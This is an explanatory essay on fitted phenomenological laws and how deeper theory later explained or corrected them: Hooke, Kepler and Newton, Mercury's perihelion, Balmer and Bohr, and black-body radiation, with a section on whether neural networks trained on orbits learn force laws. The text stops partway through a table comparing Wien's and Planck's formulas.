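# Phenomenological laws without a mechanism, and what became of them

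## What is a phenomenological law, and what does it leave out?

A phenomenological law is a formula that describes how measured quantities vary together but leaves out why they do. Scientists usually find one by fitting a formula to measurements. Physics, biology, economics and engineering all use such laws, often long before anyone can explain them. Some, like Kepler's laws of planetary motion, turned out to follow from a deeper theory. Others worked for a while and then failed. People use these laws to make forecasts, so it matters whether anyone can tell in advance which ones will keep working.

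Hooke's law, which the English natural philosopher Robert Hooke published in 1678, is among the simplest phenomenological laws. The force needed to stretch a spring is proportional to the stretch, or F = kx, where x is the extension and k is the spring constant, which must be measured for each spring. Suppose a spring stretches by 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 centimetres under loads of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 newtons (a newton is roughly the weight of a 100-gram apple). Then k is 1 newton divided by 0.02 metres, or 50 newtons per metre. The formula also gives the stretch for loads that weren't tested, so 3.5 newtons should produce 7 centimetres. The mechanics notes on MIT OpenCourseWare class relations like this as force laws, meaning relationships between a force and some measurable property of the objects involved, and this definition doesn't include a cause.

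The formula is useful, but it doesn't explain why the stretch is proportional to the load, at what load the proportionality stops, or what would change the 50 to another number. The proportionality does eventually stop, and past a point called the elastic limit the object changes shape permanently. HiLobrow's *Laws of the Universe (6)* (2017), a popular account, gives the examples of a Slinky that stays stretched and a loaf of bread that keeps its dent. The five measurements don't show where this limit is, because a spring that gives way at 6 newtons and one that gives way at 60 could produce the same five points.

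A mechanism would fill these gaps. It is an account of the parts and processes that produce a regularity, from which one can derive the regularity and its limits. Engineers have most of a mechanism for springs. Stretching a coil spring mainly twists its wire, and calculating the twist gives k = Gd⁴/(8D³n), where d is the thickness of the wire, D the diameter of the coil, n the number of turns and G the stiffness of the metal against twisting. From this formula, but not from the measurements with the five weights, one can work out that doubling the thickness of the wire makes a spring 2⁴ = 16 times as stiff, and that cutting a spring in half doubles k because it halves n.

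The atoms in the metal sit at distances where the forces between them balance. Near such a balance point, the restoring force generally has the form ax + bx² + …, where x is now the displacement of an atom. If a and b are both 1, the second term is 1% of the first at x = 0.01 and 50% of it at x = 0.5. This is why so many different materials obey Hooke's law, but only for small stretches.

### Inside the data and outside it

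Predicting the stretch at 3.5 newtons is interpolation, which means using a fitted relation inside the range of the data. Predicting a stretch of 20 centimetres at 10 newtons is extrapolation, which means using it outside that range. The arithmetic is the same in both cases (the load divided by 50), but measurements at lower and higher loads constrain only the first prediction.

A law's domain of validity is the set of conditions under which it holds to a stated accuracy. If the spring stretches 16.5 centimetres under a load of 8 newtons and the formula gives 16, its prediction is about 3% too low. That load is then inside the domain if 5% errors are acceptable, but outside it if errors must be under 1%.

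Most of the fitted laws that people argue about have one of a few shapes. One is the power law, y = c·xᵃ, where a is the exponent and c is the coefficient. Multiplying x by k multiplies y by kᵃ, so with an exponent of 1.5, quadrupling x multiplies y by 4^1.5 = 8. On logarithmic axes a power law is a straight line with slope a, because log y = log c + a·log x. Hooke's law is a power law with an exponent of 1.

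An exponential trend grows by a constant factor in each unit of time. Something that doubles every two years grows 2⁵ = 32-fold in ten. A logistic curve, y = K/(1 + A·e^(−rt)), is S-shaped. Early on it is very hard to tell apart from an exponential, but it later levels off at a ceiling K. In the comparison below, both curves start at 1. The exponential doubles at every step. The logistic has a ceiling of 100, and the ratio of the distance covered to the distance left, y/(100 − y), doubles at every step.

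| Step | Exponential | Logistic, ceiling 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 4 | 3.9 |
| 3 | 8 | 7.5 |
| 5 | 32 | 24 |
| 7 | 128 | 56 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 91 |

At step 3 the two forecasts differ by about 6%, which ordinary measurement error could easily hide. By step 10 they differ by a factor of eleven. Measurements that stop at step 3 therefore give almost no information about where the ceiling is, or whether there is one.

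### Three kinds of fitted law

Fitted laws also differ in what lies along the horizontal axis, and this affects how anyone could test them.

Some phenomenological laws relate the properties of a system to one another. Kepler's third law, for example, connects the size of a planet's orbit with the time the planet takes to go round. Astronomers can't adjust either quantity, so to test the law beyond their existing data, they have to find another planet or another set of moons.

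In other laws, people control one of the quantities, as when an experimenter testing Hooke's law chooses the weights. Neural scaling laws are another example. They relate a neural network's loss to its size, its training data or its compute, the amount of calculation spent on training. Loss is the number that training reduces; for a language model, it measures how poorly the model predicts the next piece of text, on average. Engineers can test a scaling law by training a bigger network, if they can afford to.

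Other phenomenological laws are trends in calendar time. The most famous is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. The year stands in for the actual causes, which are whatever people were doing during that time, such as investing, building factories and copying each other's methods. The trend continues only if they keep doing those things. Researchers also have to wait until 2040 to test a prediction for 2040.

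A calendar trend may even come from an input–outcome relation whose input changes over time. Suppose the error of some instrument falls with the money spent on it, as a power law with exponent −0.5, and suppose spending doubles every year. Then the error is multiplied by 2^(−0.5), or about 0.71, every year, and a plot against time shows an exponential decline. If the budget stops growing, the error stops falling, although the relation between money and error is unchanged. Anyone who extrapolates the plot against time is therefore implicitly assuming that the budget will keep doubling.

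### Cartwright's argument that the fundamental laws are the inaccurate ones

In *How the Laws of Physics Lie*, the philosopher Nancy Cartwright (1983) argued that phenomenological laws are true of real cases, while fundamental laws, such as Newton's law of gravitation or the Schrödinger equation of quantum mechanics, describe highly idealized objects in models. This reverses the natural view that fundamental laws are the true ones and fitted formulas are rough substitutes for them. Cartwright uses "phenomenological" a little differently from the definition above. She applies it to laws that describe what actually happens, and these may well have explanations, since physicists derive them inside models.

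Her main example, in the book's third essay, *Do the Laws of Physics State the Facts?*, is gravitation. The law gives the force between two bodies as F = Gmm′/r², where m and m′ are the masses, r is the distance and G is a constant. As a description of the force between any two bodies, this is false, because some bodies carry electric charge and attract or repel each other as well. Between the electron and proton in an atom, the electric force is about 10³⁹ times stronger than gravity. Adding "if there are no forces other than gravitational forces at work" makes the law true, but it then covers only the simplest cases and doesn't help explain those where gravity and electricity both matter. Cartwright concludes that there is a trade-off between truth and explanatory power.

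The obvious objection is that forces add, so the laws of gravity and electricity each correctly describe one component of the total force. Cartwright replies that the components are only a way of calculating the total force, which is the only force that exists. A body that two equal forces pull in opposite directions does not move, and she finds it odd to insist that it has been moved several feet to the left and several feet to the right. She admits that intuitions divide sharply here, and this is probably the weakest step in her argument, since plenty of physicists are happy to treat component forces as real. Her second reply, which does not depend on that step, is that most sciences, unlike mechanics, have no general rule for combining causes.

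Her evidence for this comes from engineering. When a substance diffuses, or heat or current flows, the proper theory is statistical mechanics, which derives bulk behaviour from the motion of particles. But its equations are usually too complicated to use. One engineering colleague guessed, more than forty years ago, that the theory could not handle 90% of engineering systems. Engineers use old fitted laws instead. In Fick's law of 1855, J = −D·dc/dx, for example, the flow of a substance is proportional to how steeply its concentration changes with distance.

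Even these laws have the same weakness, though. Fick's law holds only when the concentration gradient is the sole cause of the flow. If the liquid's temperature is also uneven, the temperature difference drives a flow too, called the Soret effect, and the simple formula becomes inaccurate. So Cartwright's case for phenomenological laws supports their accuracy only where people have tested them.

Cartwright later made the reach of laws her main subject. In *Fundamentalism vs the Patchwork of Laws* (1994), she wrote that she had been mistaken about her target, which should have been the belief that laws hold everywhere. She grants, for the sake of argument, that the laws of mechanics are literally true in the situations that physicists can model, but denies that this makes them universal. Her example, from the philosopher Otto Neurath, is a thousand-dollar bill that the wind sweeps across a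 city square. Mechanics supplies the force of gravity on the bill but has no model for the effect of the wind. In her view, the claim that the wind must work through forces that obey Newton's laws is a matter of faith until a model predicts where the bill lands.

Another of her examples is closer to the problem with fitted curves. Pulses of light in an optical fibre normally spread out as they travel and blur together. Under the right conditions, a second effect narrows them by just as much, so they keep their shape over long distances. When researchers first tried this in 1980, the pulses were stable because the available fibres and lasers happened to suit each other. The researchers could easily have mistaken this stability for a general property of low-loss fibre.

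### Hoefer's defence

Carl Hoefer, in *For Fundamentalism* (2008), answers that we have good reason to think some laws apply more widely. His best case is the hydrogen atom, for which physicists can solve the Schrödinger equation exactly. The solution gives a stable atom and energy levels whose differences match the energies of the light that hydrogen emits. Both results follow from the equation without a hand-picked model. Causal powers explain the atom much less well, because someone who knew only that opposite charges attract would expect the electron to crash into the proton.

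He then argues from simplicity. "A hydrogen atom is a hydrogen atom", he writes, whether in an instrument or in a living room, and nearly everything around us consists of the same few kinds of particle. If mathematical laws govern these particles in one place, the simplest hypothesis is that the same laws govern them elsewhere. He thinks Cartwright's alternative comes dangerously close to trusting a law only in the cases where someone has shown that it holds, and so refusing to generalize at all. By that standard, we could not believe that the Schrödinger equation holds inside a car engine until someone had derived the explosion in the cylinder from it, which nobody can do.

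Hoefer also concedes that quantum mechanics and general relativity are, strictly speaking, false. The laws he believes in are their ideal successors, and he says that if today's physics were final, Cartwright's view would be the more accurate one. He "wholeheartedly" recommends her philosophy to engineers.

In her reply, printed with Hoefer's chapter, Cartwright denies that she wants to stop at the cases already tested. She says a theory holds wherever its concepts can describe all the features that matter. Hydrogen atoms in different places are subject to different influences, and Hoefer's "simple" hypothesis assumes that a theory that can represent some of those influences can represent them all. In an interview with The Philosophers' Magazine, she reduced the dispute to "how big an induction you want to make".

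Even if Hoefer is right about fundamental physics, his argument gives little support to a curve without a mechanism. He can apply the Schrödinger equation in the living room as well as the laboratory because he has a reason to think that the atoms are the same in both. Someone with five measurements of a spring has no comparable reason to think that the metal at 50 newtons is in the same condition as the metal at 5. Cartwright's test is the right one for fitted laws, and it is hard to pass because a purely fitted law leaves out the features that matter.

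### Degrees of explanation

"Without a mechanism" covers a range of situations, with laws that have no explanation at all at one end. Johann Balmer's formula for the visible lines of hydrogen had none when he published it in 1885, decades before the calculation that so impressed Hoefer.

Other laws, such as neural scaling laws, have several competing explanations. These explanations can all fit the same measurements, so the measurements don't show which one is correct. Their predictions may differ only further along the curve. In the table above, one theorist might explain the first three steps by growth that feeds on itself, and another by growth that feeds on itself while using up a limited supply. Both explanations would fit the data well, but their predictions for step 10 would be very different.

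Partial explanations are also common, and they cover different parts of a law. Physicists have long treated the atomic nucleus as if it were a drop of charged liquid. Surface tension and electric repulsion explain which terms belong in the formula for its mass, but physicists get the size of each term by fitting measured nuclei. For Hooke's law, the balance of forces between atoms explains the straight line and shows that it must eventually bend. Finding the load at which a particular steel spring gives way takes a separate theory of how layers of atoms slip past one another, or a test on the spring. Anyone who wants to extrapolate most needs an explanation of where the law stops holding, which a theory that explains the shape of the curve may not provide.

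## How did Kepler's laws come to be explained by gravitation?

Johannes Kepler, a German astronomer, published three laws of planetary motion, the first two in 1609 and the third in 1619. Each planet moves along an ellipse, an oval with two special points called foci, and the Sun is at one focus. The line from the Sun to a planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times, so a planet moves faster when it is closer to the Sun. The square of a planet's period T, the time it takes to orbit the Sun, is proportional to the cube of a, half the long diameter of its ellipse. If T is in years and a is in astronomical units (AU, the average distance from the Earth to the Sun), then T² = a³. For Mars, a is 1.524 AU, so T is √(1.524³), or 1.88 years.

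Kepler's laws give no reason for the ellipse or for the exponents. Isaac Newton later explained the laws by gravitation. Historians have objected to the usual story that Kepler found them by fitting curves to the observations of the Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe.

### From Tycho's observations to the ellipse

Kepler joined Tycho in 1600 and took on the orbit of Mars. According to *Johannes Kepler* (2008) in the Complete Dictionary of Scientific Biography, he began with a circular orbit whose centre was some way from the Sun and a traditional device called an equant, a point from which the planet would appear to move at a constant angular speed. After at least seventy trials, the model gave the direction of Mars as seen from the Sun to within 2 arcminutes (an arcminute is a sixtieth of a degree). But the planet's height above or below the plane of the Earth's orbit showed that the model put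 Mars at the wrong distance from the Sun. When Kepler moved the circle to correct the distances, the error in direction rose to as much as 8 arcminutes, about a quarter of the Moon's apparent width. He trusted Tycho's observations to be more accurate than that, so he rejected the model.

Kepler was also looking for a cause. He thought that the Sun rotated and sent out a magnetic influence that swept the planets around with it and weakened in proportion to distance. A planet's speed should then be inversely proportional to its distance from the Sun. To work out where the planet would be on a given date, he had to add up a long series of distances, and he replaced this sum with the area that the line from the Sun to the planet sweeps out. He knew that the substitution was mathematically dubious, but the directions it predicted matched the observations, and the area rule became his second law.

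When Kepler applied the area rule to Mars on a circle, the 8-arcminute error came back, which suggested that the circle was wrong. Measured distances confirmed that the orbit bowed inwards. He tried an egg-shaped curve, for which he had worked out physical causes, until more accurate distances put Mars midway between the egg and the circle. He then tried a "puffy-cheeked" curve. It agreed with Tycho's observations to within their accuracy, but Kepler rejected it because of a calculation error. By this time he knew that an ellipse would fit as well. He accepted the ellipse when he saw how his magnetic force could produce one.

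Wilson (1972), in *How did Kepler Discover his First Two Laws?*, challenged the common assumption that Kepler computed a set of distances and then noticed that they lay on an ellipse. He thought it more likely that the ellipse came first. Aiton, in *How Kepler discovered the elliptical orbit*, recalls independently making a similar study of the area law, having come to doubt the historian Alexandre Koyré's claim that Kepler deduced the speed rule from the area law. In the dictionary's account, Kepler reached the area law from the speed rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Johannes Kepler* likewise puts the area law before the ellipse and treats both as products of his search for a physical cause. In the full title of his 1609 book, Kepler promised a new astronomy based on causes.

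The observations ruled out a circular or egg-shaped orbit, but they couldn't separate the ellipse from the puffy-cheeked curve. Kepler chose the ellipse partly because he believed, wrongly, that a magnetic influence sweeps the planets along. His laws are phenomenological because they hold without that mechanism.

### The nested solids

Kepler's first theory of the planets also fitted the data. In the *Mysterium Cosmographicum* of 1596, he set out to explain why there were exactly six planets and why they were spaced as they were. Euclid had proved that there are only five regular solids, shapes such as the cube whose faces are all identical regular polygons. Kepler imagined each planet's orbit as lying within a spherical shell, with one of the solids in each of the five gaps between shells.

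Geometry then fixes the spacing. If a cube just fits inside a sphere, the largest sphere that fits inside the cube has a radius 0.577 (1/√3) times that of the outer sphere. The figures below, from the Complete Dictionary of Scientific Biography, compare the farthest point of each planet's orbit with the nearest point of the next orbit out.

| Planets | Solid between them | Ratio from the solid | Ratio from Copernicus |
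|---|---|---|---|
| Jupiter and Saturn | Cube | 0.577 | 0.635 |
| Mars and Jupiter | Tetrahedron | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Earth and Mars | Dodecahedron | 0.795 | 0.757 |
| Venus and Earth | Icosahedron | 0.795 | 0.794 |
| Mercury and Venus | Octahedron | 0.577 or 0.707 | 0.723 |

Two of the five ratios are almost exact. For Mercury, Kepler replaced the sphere inside the octahedron with a larger one that fits the square formed by its edges, which raised the ratio from 0.577 to 0.707. Jupiter was still 9% off, and he wrote that "no one will wonder, considering such a great distance". He could also choose among 120 orders of the solids, which give only 30 different sets of ratios because the cube shares its ratio with the octahedron and the dodecahedron with the icosahedron. Given this choice, the adjustment for Mercury and the error he excused for Jupiter, the fit is much less impressive than it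 looks.

The same book had a rule linking planets' periods to their distances. The dictionary compares it to a square-root law, but Kepler's numbers match a slightly different formula, in which the ratio of two planets' distances is the shorter period divided by the average of the two periods. The next table compares that rule with the correct law of 1619, calculated here from modern periods, and with the distances Kepler took from Copernicus.

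| Planets | Rule of 1596 | Third law | From Copernicus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jupiter/Saturn | 0.574 | 0.545 | 0.572 |
| Mars/Jupiter | 0.274 | 0.293 | 0.290 |
| Earth/Mars | 0.694 | 0.656 | 0.658 |
| Venus/Earth | 0.762 | 0.723 | 0.719 |
| Mercury/Venus | 0.563 | 0.535 | 0.500 |

The third law does better on four of the five pairs of planets. For Jupiter and Saturn, the wrong rule is closer to Copernicus's figure, but that figure was about 5% too high.

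Once Kepler had Tycho's observations, he could no longer ignore errors of 5%. He kept the solids as a first approximation and used musical harmonies to account for the remaining differences. Thinking 3D's *Johannes Kepler's Mysterium Cosmographicum* notes that he never gave up the idea and published a second edition 25 years after the first. In 1781 William Herschel discovered Uranus, a seventh planet. The theory had no room for it because Euclid had proved that there are only five regular solids, a limit Kepler had considered a strength of the theory. The Titius–Bode law, a later formula for the spacing of the planets, fit Uranus but not Neptune.

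Kepler also offered a mechanism for the third law in his *Epitome* of 1617–1621. He argued that a planet's period should grow with the length of its path and with its mass, and shrink with the strength of the Sun's push and with the planet's volume, which caught the push. The path grows and the push weakens in proportion to the planet's distance from the Sun, a, so together they make the period grow as a², but the law requires a^1.5. Kepler made up the difference by assuming that a planet's density falls as 1/√a, accommodating his account to observations already in hand. On that assumption Mercury should be 1.6 times as dense as the Earth, but it's slightly less dense.

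### Deriving the third law from an inverse-square force

By the 1680s several people in London, including Robert Hooke, suspected that the Sun's pull weakens with the square of the distance. In 1684 the astronomer Edmond Halley asked Newton about the problem, and Newton sent him a short manuscript that grew into the *Principia* of 1687. For a circular orbit, deriving the third law takes only a few lines. Let a planet of mass m move at a steady speed v around the Sun, of mass M, at distance r.

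1. In one period T the planet travels the whole circumference, so v = 2πr/T.
2. Anything that moves steadily in a circle accelerates towards the centre at v²/r. Putting in v from the first line gives 4π²r/T².
3. Force equals mass times acceleration, so the planet needs a force of 4π²mr/T² to stay on the circle.
4. Gravity supplies GMm/r², where G is the gravitational constant.
5. Setting the two equal gives GMm/r² = 4π²mr/T².
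6. The planet's mass m cancels, and rearranging gives T² = (4π²/GM)·r³.

The exponent 3 in Kepler's third law comes from the exponent 2 in the force law. If the force weakened as 1/rⁿ, the same steps would give T² proportional to r^(n+1). With a force that weakened as 1/r, Jupiter would orbit the Sun in 5.2 years instead of 11.9.

The calculation for an ellipse is longer but gives the same formula with a in place of r. Kepler's second law, the area law, holds for any force directed at the Sun, however the force varies with distance. A planet sweeps out area at a rate of half its distance from the Sun times its sideways speed, and a force that points straight at the Sun can't change that product. The ellipse with the Sun at a focus does depend on how the force varies with distance, and an inverse-square force produces it.

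### The correction for the planet's mass

The derivation treats the Sun as fixed, but the planet pulls on the Sun as hard as the Sun pulls on the planet. Both circle their common centre of mass. If a is the distance between them, the planet's own circle has the smaller radius aM/(M + m), and the force equation becomes

GMm/a² = (4π²m/T²) · aM/(M + m).

Cancelling M and m on both sides gives Newton's corrected form:

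T² = 4π²a³ / G(M + m).

Under Newton's theory of gravitation, Kepler's third law is slightly wrong, because the ratio a³/T² is proportional to M + m, the sum of the Sun's mass and the planet's, which differs from planet to planet. With a in AU and T in years, and neglecting the Earth's mass (3 millionths of the Sun's), the ratio should equal 1 + m/M.

Jupiter has a ≈ 5.203 AU and T ≈ 11.862 years, so a³ = 140.85, T² = 140.71, and a³/T² = 1.00103. Jupiter's mass is 1/1,047 of the Sun's, or 0.00095, so the formula predicts 1.00095. The agreement is a little lucky, because a has only four digits and cubing it triples its relative error. Any true value from 5.2025 to 5.2035 AU would round to 5.203 and give an excess over 1 of between about 0.0007 and 0.0013. For Mars, which has a three-millionth of the Sun's mass, the ratio is 1.0000.

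The orbit of Jupiter's moon Io gives a better estimate of Jupiter's mass. Io orbits at a distance of 421,800 kilometres (0.00282 AU) and takes 1.769 days (0.004844 years). Dividing the cube of the distance in AU by the square of the period in years gives Jupiter's mass as 0.000955 of the Sun's. We can therefore use Io's orbit to predict how far Jupiter's own motion around the Sun departs from Kepler's third law.

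Kepler's law gave one constant for the planets, and a fit to Jupiter's moons would have given another, but he had no way to connect the two. Newton's formula shows that the constant measures the mass at the centre. The formula also applies to other stars. The two main stars of Alpha Centauri orbit each other with a ≈ 23.3 AU and a period of 79.8 years, so their combined mass is 23.3³/79.8², or about 2.0 Suns. Without the formula, a fit to the six planets Kepler knew would give no reason to expect any particular constant for Alpha Centauri.

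Gravitation also explains how the planets disturb each other's orbits. Under the Sun's pull alone, each would follow the same ellipse forever, but the other planets pull it slightly off course. In the 1840s Urbain Le Verrier in France and John Couch Adams in England inferred the existence of an unseen planet from the irregular motion of Uranus, and in 1846 observers in Berlin found Neptune within one degree of the position Le Verrier had predicted.

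The French physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out that Newton had presented his law as a generalization from Kepler's, yet if Newton's law is true, Kepler's are false. His logic was right, but an approximate law can still be a clue to a better one, which then has to explain why the approximation was good. Kepler's laws were a good approximation because the Sun holds about 99.9% of the solar system's mass.

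### Mercury's perihelion

Newton's explanation needed correcting too. An inverse-square force keeps the perihelion, the orbit's closest point to the Sun, in a fixed direction unless something else disturbs the orbit. Mercury's perihelion moves forward by about 575 arcseconds a century (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree), and the pull of the other planets accounts for about 532 of them. In 1859 Le Verrier reported an unexplained remainder of 38 arcseconds, which later measurements raised to 43.

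Le Verrier tried what had worked for Uranus and proposed an unseen planet inside Mercury's orbit. Astronomers named it Vulcan and searched for it for decades, but it didn't exist. In 1894 the American astronomer Asaph Hall tried changing the exponent in the law of gravity. If gravity weakened as 1/r^2.00000016 instead of 1/r², Mercury's perihelion would move by the observed amount. Hall had chosen the exponent to fit Mercury's orbit and had no theoretical reason for it, and measurements of the Moon soon ruled out the lunar orbit it predicted.

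Albert Einstein's general theory of relativity, completed in 1915, accounted for the remainder without any adjustable parameters. It predicts that the perihelion advances by 6πGM/(c²a(1 − e²)) radians per orbit, where c is the speed of light and e is the eccentricity, which measures how stretched the ellipse is (0.206 for Mercury). For Mercury, this is 0.1035 arcseconds per orbit, or 43.0 arcseconds over the 415 orbits it completes in a century.

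The same formula gives only 3.8 arcseconds a century for the Earth, which is why the problem showed up first at Mercury. It also shows where Newton's law is accurate. The correction depends on GM/(c²a), which is about 25 billionths at Mercury's distance from the Sun and is large only near objects such as black holes and neutron stars. Newton's theory could not have provided this limit because it does not include the speed of light.

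### Does a network that predicts orbits contain the force law?

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a neural network trained only to predict where planets go next would learn something like Newton's mechanics or only something like Kepler's geometry.

Researchers simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, on the sequences of planetary positions. The model had 109 million adjustable parameters. On systems outside its training data, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position. Even 100 steps ahead, its average squared error was about a thousandth of the error from repeating the last position.

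The researchers then trained the network a little further on a new task, predicting the gravitational force on each planet. Given 1% of the true forces in our solar system, it predicted the rest poorly. They repeated this with 10,000 simulated systems and used symbolic regression, a computer search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to find the force law implied by the network's predictions. The search returned a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One made the force depend on cos(cos(2.19m₁)) and did not include distance. As a control, Vafa and colleagues ran the same procedure on a simple predictor that received the true masses, positions and velocities. The search then recovered Newton's law all five times, which showed that the method could find the law when the predictions followed it.

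They also ran a small test on three commercial language models of 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received 450 positions of a planet and the force at 10 of them, without being told that the numbers were forces, and had to predict the forces at the rest. Most of the results were poor, although the physics the models needed is in standard textbooks. The test covered only five solar systems and the models received no further training, so it is much weaker evidence than the main experiment.

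The main result also has limits. Planets in the simulation did not pull on each other, so every orbit was a perfect Kepler ellipse. The training data contained none of the small departures from Kepler's laws that Newton's theory predicts, and a network that had found the ellipses could predict everything in it. The planet's mass also cancels in line 6 of the derivation above, so its path around a much heavier star does not reveal its mass, yet the force on it depends on that mass. Vafa and colleagues eased this problem by revealing the force at two points of each test orbit. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, and the search again produced a nonsensical law.

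Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to how Vafa and colleagues had encoded positions. Vafa's team had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated the bins as separate symbols, so the network had to learn which bins were neighbours, and it did so only roughly. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead and varied how many past positions the network could use.

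With 100 past positions, the dimensions of the ellipse could be read from the network's internal activity almost perfectly (R² ≈ 0.998, where 1 is a perfect match), and the force less accurately (about 0.9). With only two past positions, the force could be read more accurately than the ellipse, with an R² of about 0.999. The networks given the longer history, which represented orbits more as Kepler did than as Newton did, predicted more accurately.

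The two-position result is less surprising than it sounds, because over a short interval a planet's next position is roughly twice its present position minus the previous one, plus a term proportional to its acceleration. To predict the next position, a network given only two positions therefore has to compute something very close to the acceleration. The central mass was the same in every orbit Liu and colleagues simulated, so the acceleration depended on position alone. In the earlier experiment the stars ranged from 0.5 to 5 times the Sun's mass, and two positions are not enough to tell a heavy star from a light one.

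Liu and colleagues speculate that a network with Newton's force inside it would do better on orbits unlike those in its training data. They found the force by looking for it inside the network, whereas Vafa and colleagues tested whether the network could use it on a new task. A natural next test would be a system whose planets pull on each other strongly, because a force law should still work there even though ellipses will no longer describe the orbits.

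## What happened to other fitted formulas once physics explained them?

After Newton corrected Kepler's third law for the masses of the planets, the original version survived as a limiting case, the form that a more general formula approaches when some quantity, here the planet's mass, becomes negligible. Physicists later explained fitted formulas for light, heat and gases, and most of these also survived as limiting cases.

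### Balmer's formula for hydrogen

Glowing hydrogen gives off light at a few sharp wavelengths, which show up as separate lines when a prism spreads the light out. In 1885 Johann Balmer, a Swiss schoolteacher, looked for a formula to connect the four lines that Anders Ångström had measured. He found

λ = B · m²/(m² − 4),

where λ is the wavelength, m is 3, 4, 5 or 6, and B is a constant that he fitted at 3,645.6 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre). For m = 3 the formula gives 3,645.6 × 9/5 = 6,562.08, and Ångström had measured 6,562.10. For m = 4 it gives 3,645.6 × 16/12 = 4,860.80, against a measured 4,860.74. The worst of the four errors was about one part in 40,000.

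For m = 7 the formula gives a fifth line at 3,969.65 ångströms. Balmer knew of no such line and wondered whether the formula was wrong. A colleague then told him that Hermann Vogel and William Huggins had measured more hydrogen lines, some of them in the light of white stars. Vogel put the fifth line at 3,969, and the measured wavelengths of the next four were all within 0.1% of the formula's values. For m = 10 Balmer calculated 3,797.5 and Huggins had measured 3,795. The modern value is 3,797.9, so the formula was more accurate than the measurement. Balmer also listed wavelengths up to m = 17 and noted that the lines should get closer together as they approach 3,645.6, without passing it.

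Balmer was less successful when he extended the formula in another direction. He suspected that the 4 was n² with n = 2, and that other values of n might give further series of lines. With n = 3 and the same B, the first line should lie at 3,645.6 × 16/7, or 8,333 ångströms. Friedrich Paschen found the n = 3 series in 1908, but its first line is at 18,751 ångströms, 9/4 of the predicted wavelength. B has to grow in proportion to n², which Balmer could not have learned from four lines that all had n = 2.

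In *On the Constitution of Atoms and Molecules* (1913), the Danish physicist Niels Bohr derived the correct version of the formula. He pictured the hydrogen atom as one electron circling a nucleus. According to the electrical theory of the time, the electron should radiate away its energy and spiral inwards, but Bohr assumed that it could stay in certain orbits without radiating.

1. Let W be the energy needed to pull the electron out of the atom. By ordinary mechanics, an electron of charge e and mass mₑ goes round ω = √2·W^(3/2)/(πe²√mₑ) times a second.
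2. Bohr allowed only the orbits for which W = n·hω/2, where n is a whole number and h is Planck's constant, which Max Planck had introduced in 1900.
3. Combining the two equations gives Wₙ = 2π²mₑe⁴/(n²h²).
4. When the electron drops from orbit m to orbit n, the atom gives off light whose frequency is the energy difference divided by h. The frequency is therefore (2π²mₑe⁴/h³) · (1/n² − 1/m²).

With n = 2, this is Balmer's formula written in terms of frequency. To match the hydrogen lines, the factor in front must be 3.290 × 10¹⁵ per second. Bohr calculated 3.1 × 10¹⁵ from Planck's constant and the electron's mass and charge, e, without using any spectral lines. The 6% difference was within experimental uncertainty, because the calculation effectively used the fifth power of e, so a 2% error in e became a 10% error in the result.

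Bohr knew Balmer's formula and had little justification for step 2 beyond its success, so his theory gave the right pattern of lines partly because he built it to. The value of the constant is much better evidence for the theory. The theory also explained why experimenters had seen only 12 lines of the series in vacuum tubes, while astronomers had seen 33. The diameter of an orbit grows as n², and the 33rd orbit is so wide that it fits between neighbouring molecules only in an extremely thin gas.

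### The helium lines

In 1896 Edward Pickering reported a new series of spectral lines that Williamina Fleming had discovered in light from the star ζ Puppis. Balmer's formula fits them if m can also be 3.5, 4.5 and so on. Bohr noted in *The Spectra of Helium and Hydrogen* (1913) that this simple numerical relation was the reason for attributing the lines to hydrogen. In 1912 Alfred Fowler produced them in a tube of hydrogen and helium, but not in one of hydrogen alone.

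Bohr attributed them to helium atoms that had lost one of their two electrons. The helium nucleus has twice the charge of a hydrogen nucleus, which multiplies the factor in front of the formula by 4. For n = 4 the result can be rearranged:

4 · (1/4² − 1/m²) = 1/2² − 1/(m/2)².

The right-hand side is Balmer's pattern with m/2 in place of m, so an odd m looks like a half-integer.

Fowler objected that the measured ratio between the helium and hydrogen factors was 4.0016 instead of the 4 Bohr had predicted. Near hydrogen's red line, this amounts to a shift of less than 3 ångströms. Bohr replied that he had treated the nucleus as fixed. It actually moves a little, as the Sun does in Newton's theory, and a lighter nucleus moves more. The hydrogen nucleus has 1,836 times the electron's mass and the helium nucleus 7,294 times, so the ratio should be 4 × (1 + 1/1,836)/(1 + 1/7,294) = 4.00163. Fowler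 accepted the explanation.

The test depended on accurate measurements. *The spectrum of He+ as a proving ground for Bohr's model*, from the American Institute of Physics, points out that the two columns of wavelengths Pickering published in 1897 would have given ratios of 4.00101 and 4.00011, either of which would have counted against Bohr's correction.

### Wien's formula and Planck's replacement

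A black body is an object that absorbs all the light that falls on it. Experimenters approximate one with a heated cavity that has a small opening, and the glow from the opening depends only on the temperature. In 1896 Wilhelm Wien proposed that the intensity at wavelength λ and absolute temperature T is

E = C · λ⁻⁵ · e^(−c₂/λT),

where C and c₂ are constants. This was not purely a fitted formula, since Wien had a theoretical argument for it, and Planck added another in 1899. According to *The Black Body and the Quantization of the World* (2025), physicists believed for a few years that it was correct.

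The formula fitted well at short wavelengths. But when Otto Lummer and Ernst Pringsheim extended the measurements, they had to change c₂, which should have been the same at every wavelength and temperature. They needed 13,900 at a wavelength of 1.2 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) and 16,400 at 5. At 17.9 micrometres, no single value worked, and they had to increase c₂ from 17,200 to 27,600 as the temperature rose.

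Rubens and Kurlbaum (1901), in *On the Heat-Radiation of Long Wave-Length Emitted by Black Bodies*, went much further. They reflected the radiation off up to six surfaces of rock salt, which left mainly wavelengths near 51.2 micrometres. The figures below are their detector readings in millimetres, and every formula is scaled to match the measurements at 1,000 °C.

| Temperature (°C) | Measured | Wien | Planck |
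|---|---|---|---|
| −188 | −20.6 | −107.5 | −21.9 |
| 250 | 31.0 | 63.5 | 30.4 |
| 500 | 64.5 | 96 | 63.8 |
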